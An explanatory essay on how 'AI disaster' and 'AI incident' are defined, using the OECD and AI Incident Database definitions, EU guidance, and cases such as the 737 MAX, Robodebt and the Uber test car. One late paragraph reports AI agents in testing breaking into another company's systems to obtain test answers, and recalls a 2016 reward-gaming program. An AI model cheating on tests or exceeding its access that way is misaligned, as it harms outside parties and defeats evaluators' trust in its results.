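# What Counts as an AI Disaster

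## The terms, and four questions a definition must settle

In ordinary use, an AI disaster is an event in which an artificial intelligence system helps cause large-scale harm. Governments, researchers and journalists share no exact definition, and they disagree about whether such a disaster has happened. On 28 February 2026 an American missile strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people. The OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) attributes the deaths to a military AI system, while Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that human analysts failed to notice the school.

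Better evidence about what the software did could settle the factual part of this dispute, but not the part about words. Two people could agree on every detail of the strike and still disagree about whether to call it an AI disaster, because one counts any event to which AI software contributed and the other counts only events that the software caused more or less by itself.

### Incident, accident, hazard and near miss

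Much of the vocabulary comes from older safety fields, and aviation supplied the model for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. According to the database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*, an aviation accident involves loss of life or substantial damage, while an incident substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns one of them first. Aviation authorities archive and study both, and the database's founders partly credit this practice for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

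The terms changed meaning when they moved from aviation to AI. Writers on AI use "incident" for events in which people were harmed, which a pilot would call accidents, and they seldom use "accident" as a technical term. One reason may be that "accident" implies nobody meant any harm, whereas the AI records also include fraud and other deliberate misuse. The word can also sound like an excuse. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) lists earlier American strikes on civilians that officials called a "tragic incident" or a "tragic mistake", and she expects them to call Minab a "tragic accident" or something similar.

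A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. A near miss is a narrower term for events that were already moving towards harm when something stopped them. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a recent example from CNN, which cited four anonymous sources. American forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel because an intelligence report, written with the help of AI, wrongly indicated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons.

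Record-keepers classify near misses differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) classifies them as hazards. The AI Incident Database classifies them as incidents, but only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the database's editors count a near harm. They usually don't count one if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because the safeguard worked.

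| What happened | Aviation | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was hurt | Accident | AI incident | AI incident |
| Outside intervention narrowly prevented harm | Incident | AI hazard | AI incident |
| A known flaw could cause harm but has led to no event so far | – | AI hazard | AI issue |

### Two definitions of an AI incident

The nearest thing to an official definition is the OECD's. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, "directly or indirectly", to at least one of four classes of harm:

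- (a) injury to people or harm to their health, which includes mental health;
- (b) disruption of the running of critical infrastructure;
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of the law on fundamental rights, workers' rights or intellectual property;
- (d) damage to property, to a community or to the environment.

OECD staff surveyed more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws before settling on this wording, and the OECD's *Name it to tame it* reports that experts and officials deliberated for over 18 months. The paper still labels the result a draft and leaves each country free to decide which incidents to address.

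The definition is broad. It covers development as well as use, so a company that trains a model on copyrighted work without permission may cause an incident before anyone has used the product. "Use" includes misuse, so using a cloned voice for fraud qualifies. The definition sets no minimum severity and no limit on what counts as "indirectly". Perset and Aranda deal with severity by defining a narrower class of serious incidents and, within it, disasters, which disrupt a whole community or society.

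The AI Incident Database uses a shorter and looser definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system "is implicated", where the harm is to people, property or the environment. The harm need only be alleged. The editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether it is true, so their titles often use words such as "reportedly". The title of *Incident 1492* (2026), the database's record of the Minab strike, calls the targeting system "purportedly" AI-enabled and "reportedly" implicated. The existence of that record does not mean the database has found that AI caused the deaths.

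"Implicated" is also a deliberately modest word. The system must have played an important role in the chain of events but need not have been the main cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) traces an earlier wording from the database's development to 2021. That wording referred to AI systems that had caused or very nearly caused harm in the real world.

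The database is stricter than the OECD's definition in two respects, though. Its editors leave out an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, a test the OECD's definition doesn't contain. The database also requires a particular event, so an incident must be "eventy", as *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) puts it. Two years after the launch, submissions that described a risk but no event had piled up in the review queue, and the editors created a separate category for them, called "issue".

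Both wordings remain in use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adopts a definition that covers both harms and near misses, and notes that no consensus had emerged by July 2025. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues still listed it as an open problem whether an event with no actual harm should count.

### Who keeps the records

Four public collections supply most of the examples and figures in debates about AI incidents.

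The AI Incident Database opened to the public in late 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs it with UL Research Institutes, a safety-research body. Anyone can submit a news article or other document, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to the record of an existing one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) presents the database as both a catalogue of incidents and a platform for classifying them.

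The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automated. An OECD expert group formally set up in January 2023 started the monitor and develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in use since November 2024. A commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models from OpenAI then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter, and write a title and summary for each one kept. The OECD does not verify the news reports, and it warns readers not to take the monitor's contents as its official view. The phrase "AI Targeting Error" in the Minab entry is therefore most likely a language model's summary of a few early news stories, so it is poor evidence of what caused the strike.

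Charlie Pownall, a communications consultant, started the AIAAIC repository in 2019. Its name stands for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies", which suggests a wide scope, since many automated systems involve nothing an engineer would call AI. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as a sudden event that comes to public notice as a crisis, loss or disruption, and that causes or could cause harm.

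The MIT AI Incident Tracker is part of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a research project that catalogues the risks of AI. The tracker sorts events from the AI Incident Database by cause and by type of risk. Because its figures are based on the database's material, agreement between the two does not independently confirm either.

### The four questions

All of these wordings involve the same four choices. Anyone who says that an AI disaster has or has not happened has also made these choices, usually without saying so.

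1. Which systems count? The OECD's answer is any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Atherton and McGregor go wider and include the people and procedures around the software. Many members of the public probably think first of chatbots. The choice can move the date of the first disaster by decades: Crootof recalls the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people after, in her account, its combat system had marked the plane as a fighter jet. Whether that was an AI disaster depends almost entirely on whether a 1980s combat system was AI.

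2. How much must the system have contributed? At one extreme it is enough that the software was somewhere in the chain of events. At the other, the software must have acted with no person in a position to stop it. Most real cases lie between the two, with a person who approved, ignored or misread what a machine produced.

3. Which harms count? Deaths and injuries are on everybody's list. Lost money, wrongful accusations, damage to elections and breaches of copyright are on some lists and missing from others, and a definition limited to bodily harm removes most of the cases in which a government or company used software to make decisions about people.

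4. How severe must the harm be, and must it have happened at all? "Disaster" implies a threshold, which could be a number of deaths, a sum of money or the collapse of a community's ability to cope. The Chinese ship shows why the second half of the question matters. The possible consequences of a boarding were grave, but nobody has reported an injury.

The answers are independent, which is why arguments about AI disasters are so often unproductive. One person may deny that Minab was an AI disaster because the targeting software was not a chatbot, another because the decisive mistakes were human. They agree about Minab but would disagree about other cases. Even if each of the four questions had only a strict and a loose answer, there would be sixteen possible definitions.

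### What depends on the answers

Legal duties depend most directly on how these terms are defined. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident", which covers only harm that has occurred. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, uses the term "critical safety incident", which includes some cases where a model deceives its developer and raises the risk of catastrophe without hurting anyone. A company could therefore have to report an event in California but not report the same event in the EU. Sidhu and colleagues argue that such differences do more damage than differences between classification schemes. One database can use several schemes, each for a different question, but a legal definition determines what someone has to do.

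Statistics also depend on these definitions. A collection that includes near misses will hold more entries than one that does not, even if both cover the same events. The count also depends on where one incident ends and the next begins. If a single model gives the same harmful advice to a thousand people, an editor could record one incident or a thousand, and Sidhu and colleagues found no settled rule. Insurers who estimate risks and regulators who look for trends rely on whatever the record-keepers decided.

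Forecasts are harder to interpret. Futurism's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, published in March 2026, reports a fear among industry leaders that AI will cause a catastrophe comparable to the 1986 nuclear accident. The article also mentions the Minab school, where more than 160 people died, but treats the catastrophe as still to come. That is consistent only if "Chernobyl-style" refers to something other than a high death toll, as it seems to. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist quoted in the article, compares the danger to the Hindenburg, the airship that burned in 1937. That fire killed 36 people, far fewer than died in Minab, but Wooldridge says it "destroyed global interest in airships". In this sense, a disaster is an event that turns the public against a technology, which can happen only if people believe the technology was to blame. A forecaster who counts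 deaths is therefore predicting a different event from one who expects a collapse of trust, and either prediction could come true before the other.

In public debate about blame, a question about causes easily turns into a question about guilt. Marcus, in *Is AI already killing people by accident?*, written just after the strike, said that he did not know whether AI had played any part in it, and that if soldiers rolled dice to choose targets, nobody would blame the dice. Crootof also thinks it would be a mistake to blame the technology, even if investigators confirmed that AI was involved, because the Pentagon had designed the process and dismantled its own protections for civilians. Kevin T. Baker, in an essay that Longreads (2026) summarises, argues that asking whether a chatbot picked the school draws attention away from the military's long effort to shorten the time between detecting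 a target and destroying it. All three are arguing about responsibility, and a person can accept their arguments and still record the strike as an AI incident. Atherton and McGregor tell their editors that "implicated" does not mean that the system was solely responsible or that its developer broke the law.

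## What counts as an AI system

Two official definitions of an AI system are in wide use, and they are almost the same. The OECD's current definition, from November 2023, covers a machine that infers how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect a physical or virtual environment. The system's objectives can be implicit. A second sentence adds that systems differ in autonomy and in how far they adapt after release. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, repeats most of this definition, but it moves autonomy into the main sentence and says only that a system "may" adapt after deployment. A system whose behaviour never changes after release therefore still qualifies.

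### The work done by "infers"

Most of these conditions exclude almost nothing. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split the Act's definition into seven elements and explain each one. Anything that runs on a computer is "machine-based". The objectives can be implicit, and the environment can be purely digital. A system has enough autonomy if it can produce an output that nobody specified exactly, even when a person typed in every input. A tax calculator could arguably pass that test. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends almost entirely on whether it "infers", and the Commission calls the capability to infer a "key, indispensable condition".

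To infer usually means to draw a conclusion from evidence. The Commission interprets the word more broadly. In its reading, a system infers when it produces an output from an input during use, and also when it derives a model or an algorithm from data while developers are building it. The Commission ties the Act's phrase about inferring "how to generate outputs" to the building stage.

Two spam filters illustrate the difference. In the first, a programmer writes a rule that sends every email containing the word "lottery" to the junk folder. The filter makes decisions, but a person worked out how. For the second, developers supply thousands of emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and a training program finds the combinations of features that separate the two groups. Nobody wrote the resulting rule, and quite possibly nobody could have. Only the trained filter infers how to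 generate its outputs.

A system can also qualify without learning from data. The Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) include "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which people encode facts and rules and a program draws conclusions from them. The Commission's example is the early expert system for medical diagnosis, which encoded the knowledge of many doctors and drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms. Leaving such programs out would have been odd, since they were much of what computer scientists meant by AI in the 1970s and 1980s.

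But including expert systems makes the boundary hard to draw. The same recital excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", and the rules in an expert system also come from people. The difference must be that an expert system chains its rules together to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down in advance. That is a matter of degree, since a program with ten thousand rules is more likely to reason this way than one with two, and neither the Act nor the guidelines set a threshold.

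The word "infers" is also fairly new. The OECD's first definition, from 2019, covered any machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. A simple controller that reads a sensor and moves a part fits that wording but fits the 2023 wording badly, so the revision narrowed the definition's coverage of older automation.

### What the Commission leaves out

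The guidelines name four kinds of software that fall outside the definition:

- Basic data processing, meaning software that follows explicit instructions. Examples are a database query that finds last month's customers, an ordinary spreadsheet, a program that calculates an average from a survey, and a sales dashboard that draws charts but recommends nothing.
- Classical heuristics, which are problem-solving rules of thumb that programmers write in advance. The example is a chess program that looks several moves ahead and scores each position by a fixed formula.
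- Simple prediction, where a basic statistical rule would do as well. Forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average is one case, and estimating how long a customer's complaint will take from the average of past complaints is another.
- Software that speeds up or approximates well-established mathematical methods, among which the Commission mentions linear and logistic regression. This group includes some machine learning, such as a learned component that stands in for cloud physics inside a conventional weather model.

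The exclusions for simple prediction and for mathematical methods don't follow from the word "infers". The Commission concedes that some of this software can infer "in a narrow manner" and that some of it is technically machine learning. It excludes the software anyway, because its performance is too modest or because it does only basic data processing. According to the guidelines, one sign of basic data processing is that people have used the system in an established way for many years.

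Age is a strange criterion because it implies that a method can stop being AI once people are used to it. Computer scientists have complained about this habit for decades, usually because the public stops being impressed by a machine as soon as it works. The Commission has now come close to writing the habit into official guidance. In practice, a bank that still scores loan applicants with logistic regression, as banks have long done, could reasonably wonder whether its system counts as AI.

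The European Commission's guidelines are not entirely consistent. They list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques but exclude a chess program that does little except search. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 largely by searching, and most newspaper readers at the time would have called it AI. The guidelines also treat expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI in one passage but mention "non-AI medical device expert systems" in another. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected to the guidelines as soon as they were first published, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The Commission itself warns against applying the definition mechanically, says that no exhaustive list is possible, and notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

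### Collections with a wider scope

AIAAIC avoids most of these difficulties because it covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. It can include an incident involving logistic regression without anyone having to decide whether logistic regression is AI. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection holds more than 2,200 incidents reported in the media. Its entries are labelled by technology, sector and purpose, so a researcher interested only in machine learning can in principle filter out the rest.

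That policy is sensible for a library but would not work for a law, because a company needs to know whether it has a duty, and a label it can filter by later does not settle that.

The AI Incident Database's definition falls somewhere in between. Its founders wrote that no clear line separates algorithms from intelligence, so the database accepts or rejects reports under rules that grow as new cases come up. The current rules, by Atherton and McGregor, describe AI by what it can do: prediction, classification, perception, pattern recognition, reasoning and the use of language. Sensors, fixed rules and mechanical parts can belong to the system as long as one of these capabilities plays a meaningful role. Whether an organisation calls its program "AI" has no effect on whether it qualifies.

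*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, goes further and does not define AI at all. It offers a framework for classifying harms in which each user supplies a definition that suits their question. Someone studying the harms of algorithms in general might include rule-based and statistical systems, while someone else might include only generative models. This is reasonable advice for researchers, but it means two studies can apply the same framework to the same events and count different numbers of AI harms.

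### Technique or function

These wordings reflect two different ideas of what makes software AI. The first is based on technique, and counts a system as AI if it learned from data or produces its output by reasoning. The OECD and the EU mostly take this approach. The second is based on function, and counts a system as AI if it takes over a judgement that a person used to make, however simple the code. AIAAIC's scope includes everything the second idea covers, and more.

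The best argument for defining AI by technique is that learned systems fail differently from software whose rules engineers write. Someone can read a written rule, find the mistake and correct it, but a trained model has no such rule to read. It may pass every test and then fail in a situation nobody thought to test, and the remedies (better training data, broader testing, monitoring after release) are not the usual ones for a programming error. Defining AI by technique therefore groups failures with related causes, which is what people trying to prevent the next one need. It also keeps ordinary software failures out of the history of AI disasters.

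Outsiders often cannot tell which technique a system uses. As Hoffmann and Frase point out, public accounts of incidents seldom include such technical detail, so the definition depends on a fact that is usually missing. Technique is also a doubtful guide to danger. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, checked the resulting categories against a random sample of 200, and concluded that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable the model is. Capability is not the same as technique, but the finding undermines the assumption that harm comes from sophisticated methods.

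One of Hoffmann's examples is an algorithm that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. Using answers to a health questionnaire, it drastically cut many people's hours even though their needs had not changed. A lawsuit exposed errors in how it handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, which had produced wrong results for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Hoffmann classes this as an AI failure without discussing whether the algorithm used machine learning.

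The best argument for defining AI systems by function is that much of the harm comes from handing over human judgement, whatever kind of system receives it. The official who would have noticed an absurd result is no longer there, the same mistake repeats across thousands of cases, and the person affected has nobody to argue with. All of this can happen with a system that applies a fixed rule. Even within a technical definition, the European Commission explains "decision" in functional terms, describing AI systems that automate "processes that are traditionally handled by human judgement".

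The objection is that this definition is far too broad. It would include thermostats, which replaced people who judged when to put more coal on the fire, and traffic lights, which replaced police officers at junctions. The definition is also too narrow. A recommendation system might not qualify, even though it is built on machine learning, because no person ever decided which of several billion videos to show next to each of a billion users. A defender could limit the definition to judgements that have serious consequences and involve real discretion, and drop the requirement that a person used to make them. The dispute would then be about what counts as discretion.

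Three well-documented cases show how much the choice of definition matters. Two involved simple code and had very large consequences. In the third, which involved a trained model, one person died.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. In some steep manoeuvres, the engines tended to push the nose up. If the nose points too high relative to the oncoming air, the wings stop producing enough lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract the upward push. According to *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (Sterman and Quinn, 2023), MCAS pushed the nose down when it detected a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

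The aircraft had two vanes to measure that angle, one on each side of the nose, but the original MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The vane sent its reading to a flight computer, which compared it with a threshold. If the reading was too high while the wing flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS switched on.
2. The computer tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose went down. One activation could last about ten seconds.
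3. The pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column. But about five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS checked the reading again, and if it was still too high the cycle restarted.

This would have been harmless with a working sensor, because the reading would have fallen as the nose came down, and MCAS would have stopped. A broken sensor kept giving a high reading whatever the aircraft did. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the left vane read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and on the Ethiopian Airlines flight about 59 degrees higher. Comparing the two readings would have revealed the fault at once, but MCAS did not compare them. The Lion Air pilots counteracted MCAS more than twenty times before they lost control.

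The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the official figures. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 on board. The two crashes killed 346 people in total, and a diver also died while recovering bodies. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed design flaws, faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond, and management failures at both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than any single cause.

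Judged by its technique, MCAS was fairly clearly not an AI system. It compared a number with a threshold that engineers had chosen. It had learned nothing and chained no rules together. A competent reader of the design could have predicted exactly what it would do with a faulty sensor, and Sterman and Quinn report that Boeing's own engineers and test pilots knew of the problem well before the crashes. MCAS seems to fit the European Commission's description of a system that executes fixed, human-programmed rules.

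Judged by function, MCAS probably counts as an AI system. It determined whether the nose was too high and whether to push it down, without the pilot's input. That is normally a pilot's judgement, and recognising an approaching stall and lowering the nose is among the first things a student pilot learns. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like the older 737s, which lacked the nose-up tendency that MCAS corrected. One could therefore argue that MCAS took over a judgement nobody had been making, but that argument seems strained.

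Records of AI incidents have mostly included the Boeing 737 Max crashes. The OECD's automated monitor lists them in *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) on the grounds that MCAS "makes automated decisions based on sensor data", a description that also fits a thermostat. A related entry, *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020), uses similar reasoning. A language model wrote both explanations, and neither identifies anything that MCAS inferred, although the OECD's own definition of an AI system requires inference.

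Incident 3 in the AI Incident Database, *Crashes with Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS)*, lists Boeing as the alleged developer and deployer of "an AI system". Georgetown's classifiers noted on the same page that it was unclear to them whether MCAS used machine learning or "sophisticated rules". Yet another label on the page, which a machine assigned using the MIT risk taxonomy, gives the AI as the main cause.

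The death toll in the record is also incomplete, because the description covers only the Lion Air crash and its 189 deaths. The Ethiopian crash is listed separately as a "variant", the database's term for a similar event with the same system, and is labeled "unreviewed". The AI Incident Database's more recent Japanese page includes a 2026 news report with the total of 346, but the description above it still gives 189. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, copied the description, including the figure of 189. A death count based on these descriptions would therefore omit the 157 people killed in the Ethiopian crash.

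### Robodebt

Robodebt is the common name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The scheme compared these reports with the tax office's figures from employers, which often gave only a total for the year. Where the two did not match, and the person did not respond or could not supply old payslips, the software divided the annual total evenly across the fortnights and worked out a debt.

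This example illustrates the error with invented numbers and slightly simplified rules. Suppose the full benefit is $550 a fortnight. A person can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each extra dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents until it reaches zero. A shop worker earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, claims nothing, and then loses the job. From January to June the worker earns nothing, reports this truthfully and receives the full benefit.

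| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received per fortnight | None claimed | $550 |
| Correct benefit on actual earnings | None claimed | $550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $100 |

The year's pay is 13 × $2,000, or $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. On $1,000 the benefit would be $550 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100), or $100. The software therefore calculates that the worker was overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights and issues a demand for $5,850, although the worker owes nothing.

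Averaging is accurate when someone earns the same amount every fortnight. People who move on and off benefits usually have uneven earnings, since irregular work is often why they need the benefit. The government therefore applied the method to the people for whom it was least reliable.

Before Robodebt, the department's staff looked at a mismatch, contacted the employer if necessary and decided whether there was a debt. Robodebt removed most of that work and left recipients to disprove the figure, sometimes years later. The government had carried out about 20,000 such reviews a year, and at its peak the new system started about that many every week. By the time of a class-action settlement in 2021, the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from roughly 433,000 people.

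A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averages in this way would need a change in the law, but the scheme went ahead without one. Two mothers told the Commission about sons who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts, and the Commission was confident that there had been other such deaths. It also found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. Its 57 recommendations included a legal framework for automated decisions and public access to the rules behind them, so that independent experts could check those rules.

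None of this required AI as the EU defines it. Dividing by 26 is plainly basic data processing, and the European Commission lists software that calculates an average among its exclusions. If AI is defined by function, Robodebt is the clearest case of the three, because a program replaced trained staff in judging whether a person owed money.

In a similar case, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-prediction system to look for fraud in childcare benefits. It wrongly accused thousands of families, pushed many of them into debt and, as Hoffmann and Frase describe, treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk. A definition based on technique would probably include the Dutch system, because it used a predictive model, and exclude the Australian one. That distinction is useful for studying how models acquire biases, but less so for studying what happens when governments let software accuse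 people of owing money, because it puts two versions of the same disaster in different categories.

### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Hoffmann and Frase use her death as a model case of AI harm. The car's AI had difficulty classifying people as pedestrians when they crossed away from a crosswalk, so it recognised her too late.

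America's National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop. But the software kept switching its classification of her between a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her previous movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds beforehand. A safety driver sat behind the wheel but was looking at a phone.

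Both approaches include this case. Learned perception is a standard AI technique, and drivers use judgement all the time to watch the road for pedestrians.

Even here, some of the faults were in ordinary code. Uber's engineers had written the software to discard an object's history whenever its label changed. They had also built in a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid needless stops, and it used up most of the time left before the crash. Both were design decisions rather than behavior a model had learned, and a careful reviewer could have questioned them, much like the use of one sensor in MCAS.

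This exposes a weakness in defining AI by technique. The definition applies to the whole system, so a badly chosen delay in a car's hand-written code can become part of an AI failure if the car also contains a trained model, while the same kind of mistake in an aircraft without one is only a software failure. If learned systems are separated from other software because they fail differently, it would make more sense to look at which component failed. Investigators can sometimes establish that, as they did in Tempe, but most incident records come from news reports, which rarely have enough detail to show it.

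### Which cases each definition admits

| Definition | MCAS | Robodebt | Uber test car | Largest death toll among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 OECD wording and EU AI Act, as the European Commission reads it | Almost certainly no | No | Yes | 1 |
| Technique, learning only | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Function (takes over a human judgement) | Probably yes | Yes | Yes | 346 |
| AIAAIC's scope (AI, algorithms and automation) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 346 |

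Some people would restrict the label further, to language models, which would exclude all three. Robodebt is never listed as the largest toll in the table because there is no official count of the deaths connected with it.

Any claim about the deadliest AI disaster depends heavily on whether MCAS counts as AI. If it does, the toll is 346 deaths, and official investigators agree that the software helped cause them. If the two crashes count as separate events, the larger one killed 189 people. The airliner that USS Vincennes shot down, with 290 dead, would then rank higher if the ship's combat system also counted as AI. If simple automation of this kind does not count, the largest toll in the table is one death. The Minab school strike, which killed more than 150 people, would be the obvious candidate to replace MCAS, but it is disputed whether AI contributed to those deaths.

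## Whether an AI disaster must involve a language model

Some people would exclude MCAS, Robodebt and the Uber test car because to them "AI" now means language models such as those behind ChatGPT. Sean Goedecke, then a software engineer at GitHub, used the term this way in *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen* in June 2025. His title refers to AI in general, but in the text he writes of the first "AI language model disaster". He concedes in a footnote that AI has already contributed to many deaths through self-driving cars, industrial accidents, military targeting and autonomous drones, but he sets these aside because he is writing about language models.

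### Goedecke's comparison and his prediction

The essay opens with early disasters in two older technologies, rail and air travel. Locomotion No. 1, which Goedecke calls the first public passenger locomotive, began service in September 1825. The first railway disaster with mass casualties came about seventeen years later, in May 1842, when a train to Paris derailed and at least fifty passengers died in a fire. The first passenger flight was in May 1908, and eleven years later an airliner broke up on its way to Milan, killing all twelve passengers. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and when Goedecke wrote, nothing comparable had happened with a language model.

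He then asked what the first such disaster might look like. A chatbot might encourage someone to commit a mass shooting, or officials might base a harmful policy on a chatbot's bad advice. But in both cases a person takes the final step, so he was unsure how much of the blame would fall on the model. He also thought language models were not persuasive enough to turn anyone into a mass shooter.

Goedecke expected the first widely recognised AI disaster to involve an agent, meaning a language model that runs in a loop and takes actions with tools. An agent can keep going wrong without anyone approving each step, whereas a chatbot can only make suggestions. His best guess was an AI-powered Robodebt, in which a government or company connects an agent to a debt-recovery, healthcare or landlord system and it harasses people, denies them cover or evicts them.

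### The case for counting only language models

Goedecke does not defend the restriction, and a writer is free to choose a subject. But anyone who wants "AI disaster" to mean a language-model disaster in general does need an argument, which would probably go like this:

1. Language models are a new technology.
2. They fail in ways that older systems did not.
3. Pooling them with older systems hides those failures, and makes the older record look like a better guide to the future than it is.

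The first premise is mostly right. MCAS and the Uber car's software each did one task, though the car's was harder. *When AI Fails, What Works* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers moved from building a separate model for each task to training one general model and adapting it to many. The same chatbot helps with homework, insurance claims and grief, including in situations its developers never tested. But language models still learn from data, as the Uber car's perception system did, so they aren't entirely different from earlier systems.

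The evidence for the second premise is mixed. A lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, describes a failure that no earlier kind of software could have produced. According to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026), Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to cut her epilepsy medication without medical supervision and to hide this from her doctors. Reporters reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and the chatbot and found she had expressed worries about the plan at least 158 times. OpenAI called her death heartbreaking and pointed out that it involved an older version of ChatGPT. If the allegations are true, the harm came from months of personal, fluent reassurance, which a faulty sensor or a badly chosen threshold could not have given.

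Agents are a weaker example of a new kind of failure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems to find the answers to the test. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), rejected the word "rogue" and said that the agent had done what it was asked to do, by cheating. Researchers knew about this fault long before ChatGPT. In 2016 OpenAI described a program, with no language model, that had learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. The 2026 agents had the same fault, but they could reach another company's systems.

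The paper by Popchanovska and colleagues also illustrates the third premise. It opens with the risks of language models and promises particular emphasis on them, but its data are 9,705 news articles from three collections, including AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, that cover AI of every kind. The researchers acknowledge that the collections define harm and incident differently, but combine them because all three document actual or potential harm from AI systems. Combining them is reasonable for a broad survey of how organisations respond when AI goes wrong, but less useful to someone who wants to know what works when a chatbot encourages a delusion, because a response that worked for a face-recognition system may not help.

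The best argument for the narrow definition is that older AI's safety record, good or bad, is little evidence about language models. But labeling each case by technology and counting the groups separately would solve this without changing the meaning of "AI disaster". Leaving out the older cases would also lose lessons that apply to language models. The safety driver in Tempe was looking at a phone because the car usually drove itself, and people who supervise a usually reliable language-model agent are likely to stop paying attention for the same reason.

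### The case for counting every kind of AI

Under the broad reading, harm determines what counts as an AI disaster. A bereaved family suffers the same loss whether or not the software that contributed to the death was trained on text, and the OECD's definition of an AI incident doesn't mention language models.

This is true, but a regulator can care about every death and still have good reasons to treat one technology separately. Regulators also need to know the cause, because they have to decide what to stop. After the second 737 MAX crash, they grounded the MAX and left other airliners flying. Some recent AI laws apply only to frontier models.

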